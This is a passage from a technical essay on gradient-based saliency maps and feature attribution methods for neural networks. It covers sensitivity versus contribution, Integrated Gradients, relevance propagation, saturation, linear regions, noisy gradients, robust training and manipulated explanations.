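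With Qwen-3-32B, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 53.0–54.4% with the ℓ1 norm and to 51.0–51.9% with the dot product. With Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 24.3% to 28.6–36.7% with the norm and to about 39% with the dot product. The better rule again depended on the model, but the evidence is weak because the result also depends on how well the instructions were rewritten. In one Llama run with the norm, the share of dialogues in which the user's whole request was fulfilled fell from 57% to 7%.

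## Sensitivity and contribution are different questions

The choice of norm and the treatment of the sign determine only how to display a derivative. Samek and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a derivative does not explain a classifier's decision, however one displays it.

### An argument against derivatives as explanations

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a decision is to say what in the image speaks for the class, such as what speaks for the presence of a car.
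2. A partial derivative says what change would make the image belong more or less to the class.
3. Therefore a partial derivative does not explain the decision.

For small changes, the second premise is true of the signed gradient by definition. A map made with a norm gives even less information, because it omits the direction of the change. The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that the derivative alone doesn't show what counts as evidence for the class. This is correct too. In the score $2x_1 - 2x_2$, the second pixel adds 2 when $x_2 = -1$ and subtracts 2 when $x_2 = 1$, but the gradient is the same in both cases.

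The first premise is the doubtful one, because it stipulates what "explain" means. People often explain an outcome by saying what would have changed it, and Baehrens and colleagues had defined the explanation of a decision as a gradient. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would help. The argument therefore shows that a derivative leaves one question unanswered, not that it explains nothing. Later in their paper, Samek and colleagues say more mildly that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem".

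Ancona and colleagues use two investments to show that sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders and both be correct. The investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, grow to a capital of $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. Suppose somebody put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second only \$10,000.

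In a linear model, multiplying each derivative by the amount invested converts sensitivity exactly into contribution. The two can still rank the inputs differently, as they do in Ancona and colleagues' own linear example, so their claim that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear is misleading. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two types of explanation separately, since they capture different aspects of the model.

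A question about contribution is also a what-if question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. The dispute is therefore about whether the user has in mind a tiny change to the present image, which a derivative describes, or the much larger change from a reference input to that image, which a contribution describes.

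### A flat score and a pixel at the reference

Saturation is the hardest case for the derivative. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, although the whole score is due to $x$ being 2 rather than 0. The gradient therefore fails a requirement set by Sundararajan and colleagues: if an input differs from the reference in only one value and the scores differ, that value must receive a nonzero attribution.

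A derivative of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change, because moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the score. But it misleads anyone interested in larger changes, since lowering $x$ to 0.5 would halve the score. Saturation is therefore a problem even for a user who only wants to know what would change the outcome.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) traces the problem to ReLUs that are off, which block the derivative but can still carry information. Here the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is off at $x = 2$, and the score is 1 because the unit is off.

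Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a photograph brightens from black to its normal appearance. The output for the correct class rises steeply while the image is still dark, then barely changes as the image approaches normal brightness. A good classifier should behave this way, because slightly darkening a photograph of a goldfinch doesn't change which bird it shows.

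The opposite case is a pixel with a large derivative whose value equals the reference, so that it contributes nothing. Both cases occur together in the score

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 5x_2$$

at the input (2, 0), with (0, 0) as the reference. The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference. The table compares the gradient with three methods that aim to measure contribution:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
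|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 5 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A saliency map would show only $x_2$, although all of the score comes from $x_1$. Of the other three methods, only Integrated Gradients finds $x_1$'s contribution.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input is the simplest of the three:

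$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Like the dot product for word vectors, the gradient times the input value estimates how much the score would fall if the value became zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model such as the investment example. It fails at a saturated input because the slope at the current value is zero.

It also gives zero to every pixel whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even when the gradient has none, so the map's cleaner look may come from the photograph.

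Which pixels disappear from a gradient-times-input map depends on an arbitrary choice of which brightness to encode as zero. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a second version for values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer's biases so that both versions gave the same output for every digit. The two versions had identical gradients but different gradient-times-input maps.

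A one-pixel example shows why. With the score $3x$, a black pixel (0) gets 0 and a white pixel (1) gets 3. In the second coding, the same score is $3x + 3$, so a black pixel (−1) gets −3 and a white pixel (0) gets 0. White pixels can now never appear in the map.

### Adding up gradients from a reference input

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the image $x$:

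$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturated network, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the reference, a property called completeness. Each attribution can therefore be expressed as a share of the total. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues report that bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of a network's prediction score, and all other pairs for −3%. Derivatives do not add up to the score, so a gradient map can't be used to calculate such shares.

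The method needs between 20 and 300 gradients per image to come within 5% of the exact integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. The choice of reference is a bigger difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image because it contains no objects. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so a map for a picture of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which the reference is zero, standing for missing information. The method would then give no importance to a blood sugar level of zero, even though a patient with that level would be in mortal danger.

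Other references have their own drawbacks. Using a blurred copy of the photograph gives more weight to fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Using the image that differs most from the photograph avoids overlooking any colour, but that image contains a lot of information about the photograph and so does not represent absence. With random noise, pixels that happen to match the noise get zero contribution. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem, but one still has to choose a noise distribution.

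Kindermans and colleagues showed how far the reference can distort a map. They added a checkerboard to every digit and cancelled it in the network's first layer, yet the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps because the reference was still a uniform image. Adding the checkerboard to the reference as well leaves $x - x'$, the gradients along the path, and therefore the map unchanged. The reference should therefore be a particular image that is recoded whenever the inputs are, rather than a fixed list of numbers.

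Even with an agreed reference, reasonable methods can assign different contributions. Take the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole score of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the score over all orders. Whichever input comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

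Integrated Gradients was originally claimed to be the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that do determine the method. With such results, users can see which axioms lead to which method, but they still have to decide which axioms they want.

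One number per pixel can't describe how pixels jointly affect the score. In the example with the minimum, removing either input alone lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved for five methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, that the attributions of every group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group only if the network behaves linearly.

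### Passing the score back layer by layer

Samek and colleagues favour layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the relevances of all pixels add up to the score. Let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of unit $i$ multiplied by its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer. The ε rule is then

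$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

If a unit with a relevance of 8 receives 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 6 and 2 (with $\varepsilon = 0$). The sign of each relevance shows whether the input is evidence for or against the class, and a pixel's red, green and blue relevances can be added without a norm.

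The rule becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. If the unit receives 3 and −2.9, the relevances are 240 and −232. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ reduces them to about 21.8 and −21.1, but their total is then 0.7 instead of 8, so relevance is no longer conserved. A second rule divides relevance among positive and negative inputs separately. With the settings that Samek and colleagues used, it gives 16 and −8, which preserves the total, but other settings would give different maps.

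Biases cause a further problem. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. The rule above, with $\varepsilon = 0$, gives relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, so the map depends on how a network calculates its score as well as on the score itself. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

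Ancona and colleagues avoid this by including each bias in the sum in the denominator. Both networks then give the pixels 3 and −1, which add up to 2 instead of the score of 1 because the remaining −1 goes to a bias. Ancona and colleagues also show that in any ReLU network this version is the same as gradient times input, so it has the same problems with zero-valued pixels and saturation. In the table above, the whole score goes to the constant 1.

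DeepLIFT, the method of *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids saturation by comparing each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input. In the saturated network, the hidden unit falls from 1 at the reference to 0 at the input, which raises the score by 1, and DeepLIFT attributes this increase to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues say that layer-wise relevance propagation also avoids saturation by using a reference, but that can't be right for the ε rule in a ReLU network.

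### Why one map cannot answer both questions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no saliency map can, in general, measure both sensitivity and contribution. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that switch on the same units, so a map of sensitivity should be the same throughout such a region. A map of contribution should be complete, which they define broadly to mean that one can recover the score from the map and the image. These two requirements conflict because a linear function of $n$ inputs has $n$ slopes and a constant, while a map holds only $n$ numbers.

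They illustrate the conflict with a score that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, the results are:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two Integrated Gradients results counter-intuitive because the score is more sensitive to $x_1$ at all three points. The results are counter-intuitive only if they are read as measures of sensitivity. At (1.5, 1.5), $x_2$ contributed more because it accounted for most of the score's rise as both variables went from 0 to 1.

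Their own solution keeps the gradient and adds a separate list of contributions for the biases. In a ReLU network, the two parts together give the score exactly:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\, x_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_k}\, b_k$$

For the saturated network at $x = 2$, this credits the whole score to the constant 1 and nothing to $x$. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't tell a user which part of the image mattered. In convolutional networks, each bias acts at every position in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret can draw the bias terms as maps and add them to the input's map.

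### What a contribution does not tell about changes

Bilodeau and colleagues made the reverse of Samek and colleagues' complaint, proving that methods designed to measure contribution can fail completely when people use them to predict the effect of a change. Ruishan Liu and colleagues, for example, used Shapley values this way when they took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

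The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete here means the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the reference inputs. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

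Two models with one input show the idea:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x)$$

$A$ and $B$ both equal 0 at the reference $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete method gives $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But the derivative at $x = 1$ is +1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, so raising $x$ slightly raises $A$ and lowers $B$.

The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might respond to an input near its present value. If a user has to decide which of the two is true from the attribution alone, the probabilities of a correct answer under each possibility add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood of interest to give the attribution any desired value. This requires the class of possible models to include enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and some reference inputs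 to lie outside the neighbourhood.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, or to SmoothGrad or LIME. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but they proved a different and narrower claim.

They also state that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to an input, provided the changes are small enough. This is too strong as written, because it requires one step size that is small enough for every differentiable model, whereas the proof chooses a step size for one model at a time. A constant function and a very steep parabola at its lowest point both have a derivative of zero, but for any fixed step, some parabola is steep enough that its output changes substantially within that step. The claim holds for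 any single model, or if there is a limit on how quickly the derivatives can change.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave that badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether each method could predict if raising the input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, including the gradient, even though the theorem does not apply to it.

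A complete method can still be right about contribution. In model $B$, the input raised the score from 0 to 1, so an attribution of 1 is correct. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that there is a problem even with measuring contribution. It proves that scores for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

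Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it on the model. For example, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray, a researcher can change the watermark's pixels and run the network again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten such pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The estimate assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

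## How far a derivative can be trusted beyond a tiny step

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but any real change to an image has a definite size. To state exactly what the gradient guarantees, choose a tolerance $\eta > 0$. If the class score is differentiable at the image $x_0$, there is a radius $r > 0$ such that every change $d$ with $\|d\|_2 \le r$ satisfies

$$\big| S(x_0 + d) - S(x_0) - \nabla S(x_0) \cdot d \big| \le \eta \, \|d\|_2$$

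For any tolerance $\eta > 0$, the definition of the derivative guarantees a radius within which the error of the prediction is at most $\eta$ times the size of the change, but it doesn't guarantee that this radius is large enough to be useful. The radius depends on the network, the image and the tolerance, and a saliency map doesn't show it.

### A steady slope with a ripple

A function of one variable shows how badly a correct derivative can mislead:

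$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(500x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(500x)$$

The ripple never moves the function by more than 0.01, so a graph of $f$ from 0 to 1 looks almost like a straight line. But the ripple's slope reaches 0.01 × 500 = 5 in either direction, so the derivative swings between −4 and 6. At $x = 0$ it is 6, and its predictions fail quickly as the step grows:

| Step from $x = 0$ | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
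|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0058 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.995 |

The sign can also be wrong. At $x = \pi/500 \approx 0.0063$ the derivative is −4, yet the function rises by about 1 when $x$ increases by 1. The derivative is negative at about 44% of all points, although the function rises over every step longer than 0.02.

Averaging the derivative over nearby points, as SmoothGrad does, recovers the trend. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average is 1.00 everywhere. This average is more accurate than the raw derivative for a step of 1, but the raw derivative is far more accurate for a step of 0.001 from $x = 0$.

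### Linear pieces and the borders between them

The derivatives of ReLU networks can also change abruptly. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the layers are equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Max-pooling aside, all images with the same active units therefore have the same gradient. These images form a region with flat sides, and a unit switches at each side. The unit's output is zero when it switches, so the gradient jumps without a jump in the score, as the unit's weights suddenly start or stop contributing to the gradient.

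Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance from an image to the nearest border. If $z_j$ is the weighted sum entering unit $j$, including its bias, then

$$r = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla z_j\|_2}$$

The small network from the backward pass has the score $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$. At the input (1, 0.5), the weighted sums are 1.5 and −0.5, and their gradients have lengths √5 and √2, so the distances to the borders where the ReLUs switch on or off are 0.67 and 0.35. The gradient of the score, (2, −1), therefore gives the exact change in score for any step shorter than 0.35. A step to (0.75, 0.75) just reaches the nearer border, and the score falls from 1.5 to 0.75, as predicted. For a step twice as long in the same direction, to (0.5, 1), the predicted score is 0, but the actual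 score is −1.5.

Lee and colleagues measured this radius for the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in MNIST. They also trained networks with an added term, called ROLL, that pushes the borders away from the training images:

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Regions containing the 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, same accuracy | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
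| ROLL, slightly lower accuracy | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

In the standard network, each test image lay in a different region. For half of the images, changing one suitably chosen pixel by about 0.005 was enough to switch a unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is between one and two grey levels of an 8-bit image.

Regions can be too large. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7. The gradient for a given class is the same throughout a region, so these two digits would have identical saliency maps for that class. ROLL also helped much less on the photographs in Caltech-256, where it reduced the median change in the gradient within a small neighbourhood by only about 6%.

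The number of units largely determines how close the borders are. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST and found that the average distance to the nearest border, multiplied by the number of units, stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5. For a network with 1,000 units, the average distance would be about 0.0004 to 0.0015. If the same rule held for an ImageNet classifier with millions of units, the distance would be around a millionth, but they did not test such networks.

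Hanin and Rolnick's results suggest that extreme ripples are unusual. One can build a network with 34 units whose output zigzags 1,024 times, but adding a little random noise to its weights removes most of the zigzags. In the networks they trained, a straight line through the space of images crossed roughly as many linear regions as there were units, whereas the theoretical maximum grows exponentially with the number of units.

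The gradient can still be useful when a border is nearby, because switching one unit out of thousands may hardly change it. The prediction stops being exact at the radius in the formula, but it may remain good beyond that. How good it is for a given step depends on how much the gradient changes over that step.

Borders can also become sparser near the data during training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a measure of how densely borders fill the space around the data and uses it to bound how much the output varies there. The paper cites experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training images dropped late in training, while the network became harder to fool with small changes to the input.

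### Fluctuating derivatives in image classifiers

Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy of itself and plotted the three colour derivatives of one pixel along the way. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the original and the copy looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The derivatives still changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

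A change like this is tiny at each pixel but large overall. For a photograph with 150,528 values, its Euclidean length is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$, thousands of times the median radius for the digits. The path can therefore cross many borders. However, the plot shows only one pixel of one photograph, so we can't tell from it how common such fluctuations are.

Depth may be one reason a derivative is unreliable beyond a tiny step. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values for untrained networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs per layer. With one hidden layer, the derivatives formed a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, they looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

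The gradient is a sum over all routes through active units from input to output, and each route contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. A unit active for one input is then active for the other with probability 1/2, so a route through $L$ layers that is active for one input is active for the other with probability $1/2^L$. With random weights, the contributions of different routes are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

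Residual connections slow this decline. In networks that combine them with batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

This analysis doesn't prove that a trained classifier's gradients are white noise. It assumes that one quarter of the units are active for both images, but two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same units. It also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to decrease during training.

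### Are noisy maps right about the network?

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for noisy saliency maps. The maps may be faithful, in which case pixels scattered over the photograph are central to the network's decision. Or the gradient may fluctuate locally, making it a poor summary of a network that behaves more regularly over larger changes. They suspected the second explanation, but presented it as a conjecture that needed more evidence.

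In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that the noise instead comes from irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs. They remove it by applying a threshold at every layer of the backward pass. This produces cleaner maps, but so does guided backpropagation, whose maps reveal little about the class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of a model or results from the limits of the method.

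Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies the size of the change. Even a very noisy map is correct by definition for small enough changes, and it can also be useful for somewhat larger ones. In Wang and Wang's experiment, small steps along the gradient's sign raised the class score, but that is the most favourable direction. In most other directions, the predicted effects of the pixels largely cancel, and errors in the prediction matter more.

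For a large change, such as repainting a dog's ear, the gradient may be misleading because it can reflect a small local fluctuation in the network's output rather than the overall trend. A noisy map can therefore accurately describe how the network responds to tiny changes but be a poor summary of how it responds to large ones.

### Networks whose gradients look like the object

Some networks have much cleaner gradients without any change to the saliency method. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps sharper, and that after training, averaging the maps over noisy copies of an image made them sharper still. Adversarial training, which makes a network's answers robust to small changes in the image, has a stronger effect.

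Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM*, compared two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with adversarially trained versions. They used 1,735 photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks showed outlines of objects, such as a goblet, while those of the ordinary networks looked like noise.

The robust networks' gradients were also much more stable. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to each photograph and compared the maps before and after. By rank correlation, the robust networks' maps were about 36 times as similar as those of the ordinary networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03, so the noise almost completely reordered the pixels in their maps. But the robust networks were less accurate, scoring 50.94% instead of 68.86% for GoogLeNet and 56.25%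 instead of 75.59% for ResNet-50.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for the clean gradients. Realistic images make up only a thin part of the space of all possible images, and this part is called the data manifold. A change along the manifold turns one realistic image into another, while a change off it, such as adding random speckle, makes the image unrealistic.

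Suppose every realistic image has $x_2 = 0$, and compare two scores:

$$S_{\text{ordinary}} = x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad S_{\text{robust}} = x_1$$

The two scores agree on every realistic image, so they have the same accuracy on those images. But the ordinary score has gradient (1, 10) and the other has gradient (1, 0), so a saliency map of the ordinary score mostly shows $x_2$, which never varies among realistic images. A penalty on large gradients can remove the 10 without reducing accuracy, whereas shrinking the 1 would weaken the classifier's response to real differences between images. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expect robust training to reduce sensitivity off the manifold first.

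They also prove that the two ways of describing the improvement are equivalent for very small random noise. In the example, changes off the manifold account for 100/101 of both the ordinary score's average squared response to noise and the gradient's squared length. These two fractions are always equal in the limit of small noise, so a network is insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the manifold.

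A gradient can lie along the manifold without highlighting the object, because backgrounds also vary between realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the class, and the distractor, which is the rest. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor, and suggest that robust networks come close to this.

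They tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated the directions along the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to changes off the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With very strong robust training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

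They measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. In another test, on digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor, both the ordinary and the robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much greater for the robust network.

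Srinivas and colleagues do not prove that robust training makes a classifier insensitive to changes off the manifold, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier. With many diverse classes, the background may carry information about the class, so even the best classifier's gradient could cover the whole image.

As with the norm penalties, a robust network's clean map doesn't explain the ordinary network's decisions. Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made an ordinary network's maps up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of its robust counterpart. A user could mistake the smoothed map for evidence that the ordinary network relies on outlines as the robust one does.

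### Training the same network again

If the fluctuations in a gradient reflect the class, they should reappear when one trains the network again. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and training order. For each image, they compared the average gradient $\mu$ with the standard deviation $\sigma$ between networks:

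$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

This signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The average squared length of a gradient is $\|\mu\|_2^2 + \|\sigma\|_2^2$, so the share common to all the networks is $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, or about 16% to 26%. The rest depends on chance in training, even though the networks were about equally accurate. In a few examples that Woerl and colleagues picked for their variability, the highlighted areas barely overlapped.

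The definition uses signed gradients, so these figures don't apply directly to maps made with a norm. Absolute values can't cancel, and even pure noise has a stable average magnitude. If a derivative follows a bell curve centered on zero, the ratio for its absolute value is about 1.3, even though only its typical size is consistent across networks. Grad-CAM maps also contain no negative values, so their ratios of 0.82 to 3.17 at the top layer may overstate the method's advantage.

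Starting every network from the same weights helped only partly, raising the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83 in one experiment. Wider layers also raised the ratio, while more layers, ReLUs and max-pooling lowered it. Kinks are not the only cause of low ratios, because a VGG-19 network with a smoothed ReLU still had a ratio of only 0.585.

Averaging the gradients of 50 networks should improve the ratio about sevenfold, since random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of networks. The averaged map is useful to a scientist who uses the classifier only as a tool for learning which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but it doesn't help explain a decision made by one particular network.

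Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, also changed the training data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet, with 500,000 photographs each, and compared the 500 brightest pixels in the two maps. On average, 6.1% of the pixels in at least one of the two sets were in both, which corresponds to about 57 shared pixels. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224 × 224 map would share about five, so the maps overlap more than they would by chance, but most of their brightest pixels differ.

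SmoothGrad doubled this overlap to 0.122. Its maps also moved further from the plain gradient as the noise level rose, which Ye and Farnia call a loss of fidelity. That term fits when the user wants to know about tiny changes. For larger changes, the smoothed gradient may be more faithful than the plain one, as it is for long steps in the ripple example.

Ye and Farnia also included a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information through attention. Their transformer, Swin-T, uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so its gradient changes continuously, though it can still change fast. These are the overlaps between the 500 brightest pixels for pairs of different architectures:

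| Pair of networks | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Swin-T's maps agreed least with those of ResNet-50 and somewhat more with those of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. This comparison doesn't show whether retraining changes a transformer's maps less than a convolutional network's, because it includes no pair of transformers. Woerl and colleagues left transformers for future work.

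### The same prediction with a different map

Deliberate changes to an image can distort its map more than random noise does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two images can look identical and receive the same label but have very different maps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can alter an image to produce a map of their choice while keeping all the class probabilities almost the same. A map that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence if the image came from someone else with an interest in the outcome.

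Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same score. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface, so moving along the surface doesn't change the score, but it does turn the gradient where the surface bends sharply.

For example, let the score be the distance from the origin, $S = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. Inputs with equal scores then form circles. At (0.01, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0, 0.01) it is (0, 1). The two inputs are only 0.014 apart and have the same score, but the map highlights only the first pixel at one and only the second pixel at the other. On a circle of radius 10, a move of the same length would turn the gradient by less than a tenth of a degree.

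The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. They therefore replace the ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right)$$

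A large β gives almost the original ReLU, and lowering it makes the bends gentler. With β around 1, the maps were less noisy and much harder to manipulate. They look similar to SmoothGrad's maps but need only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

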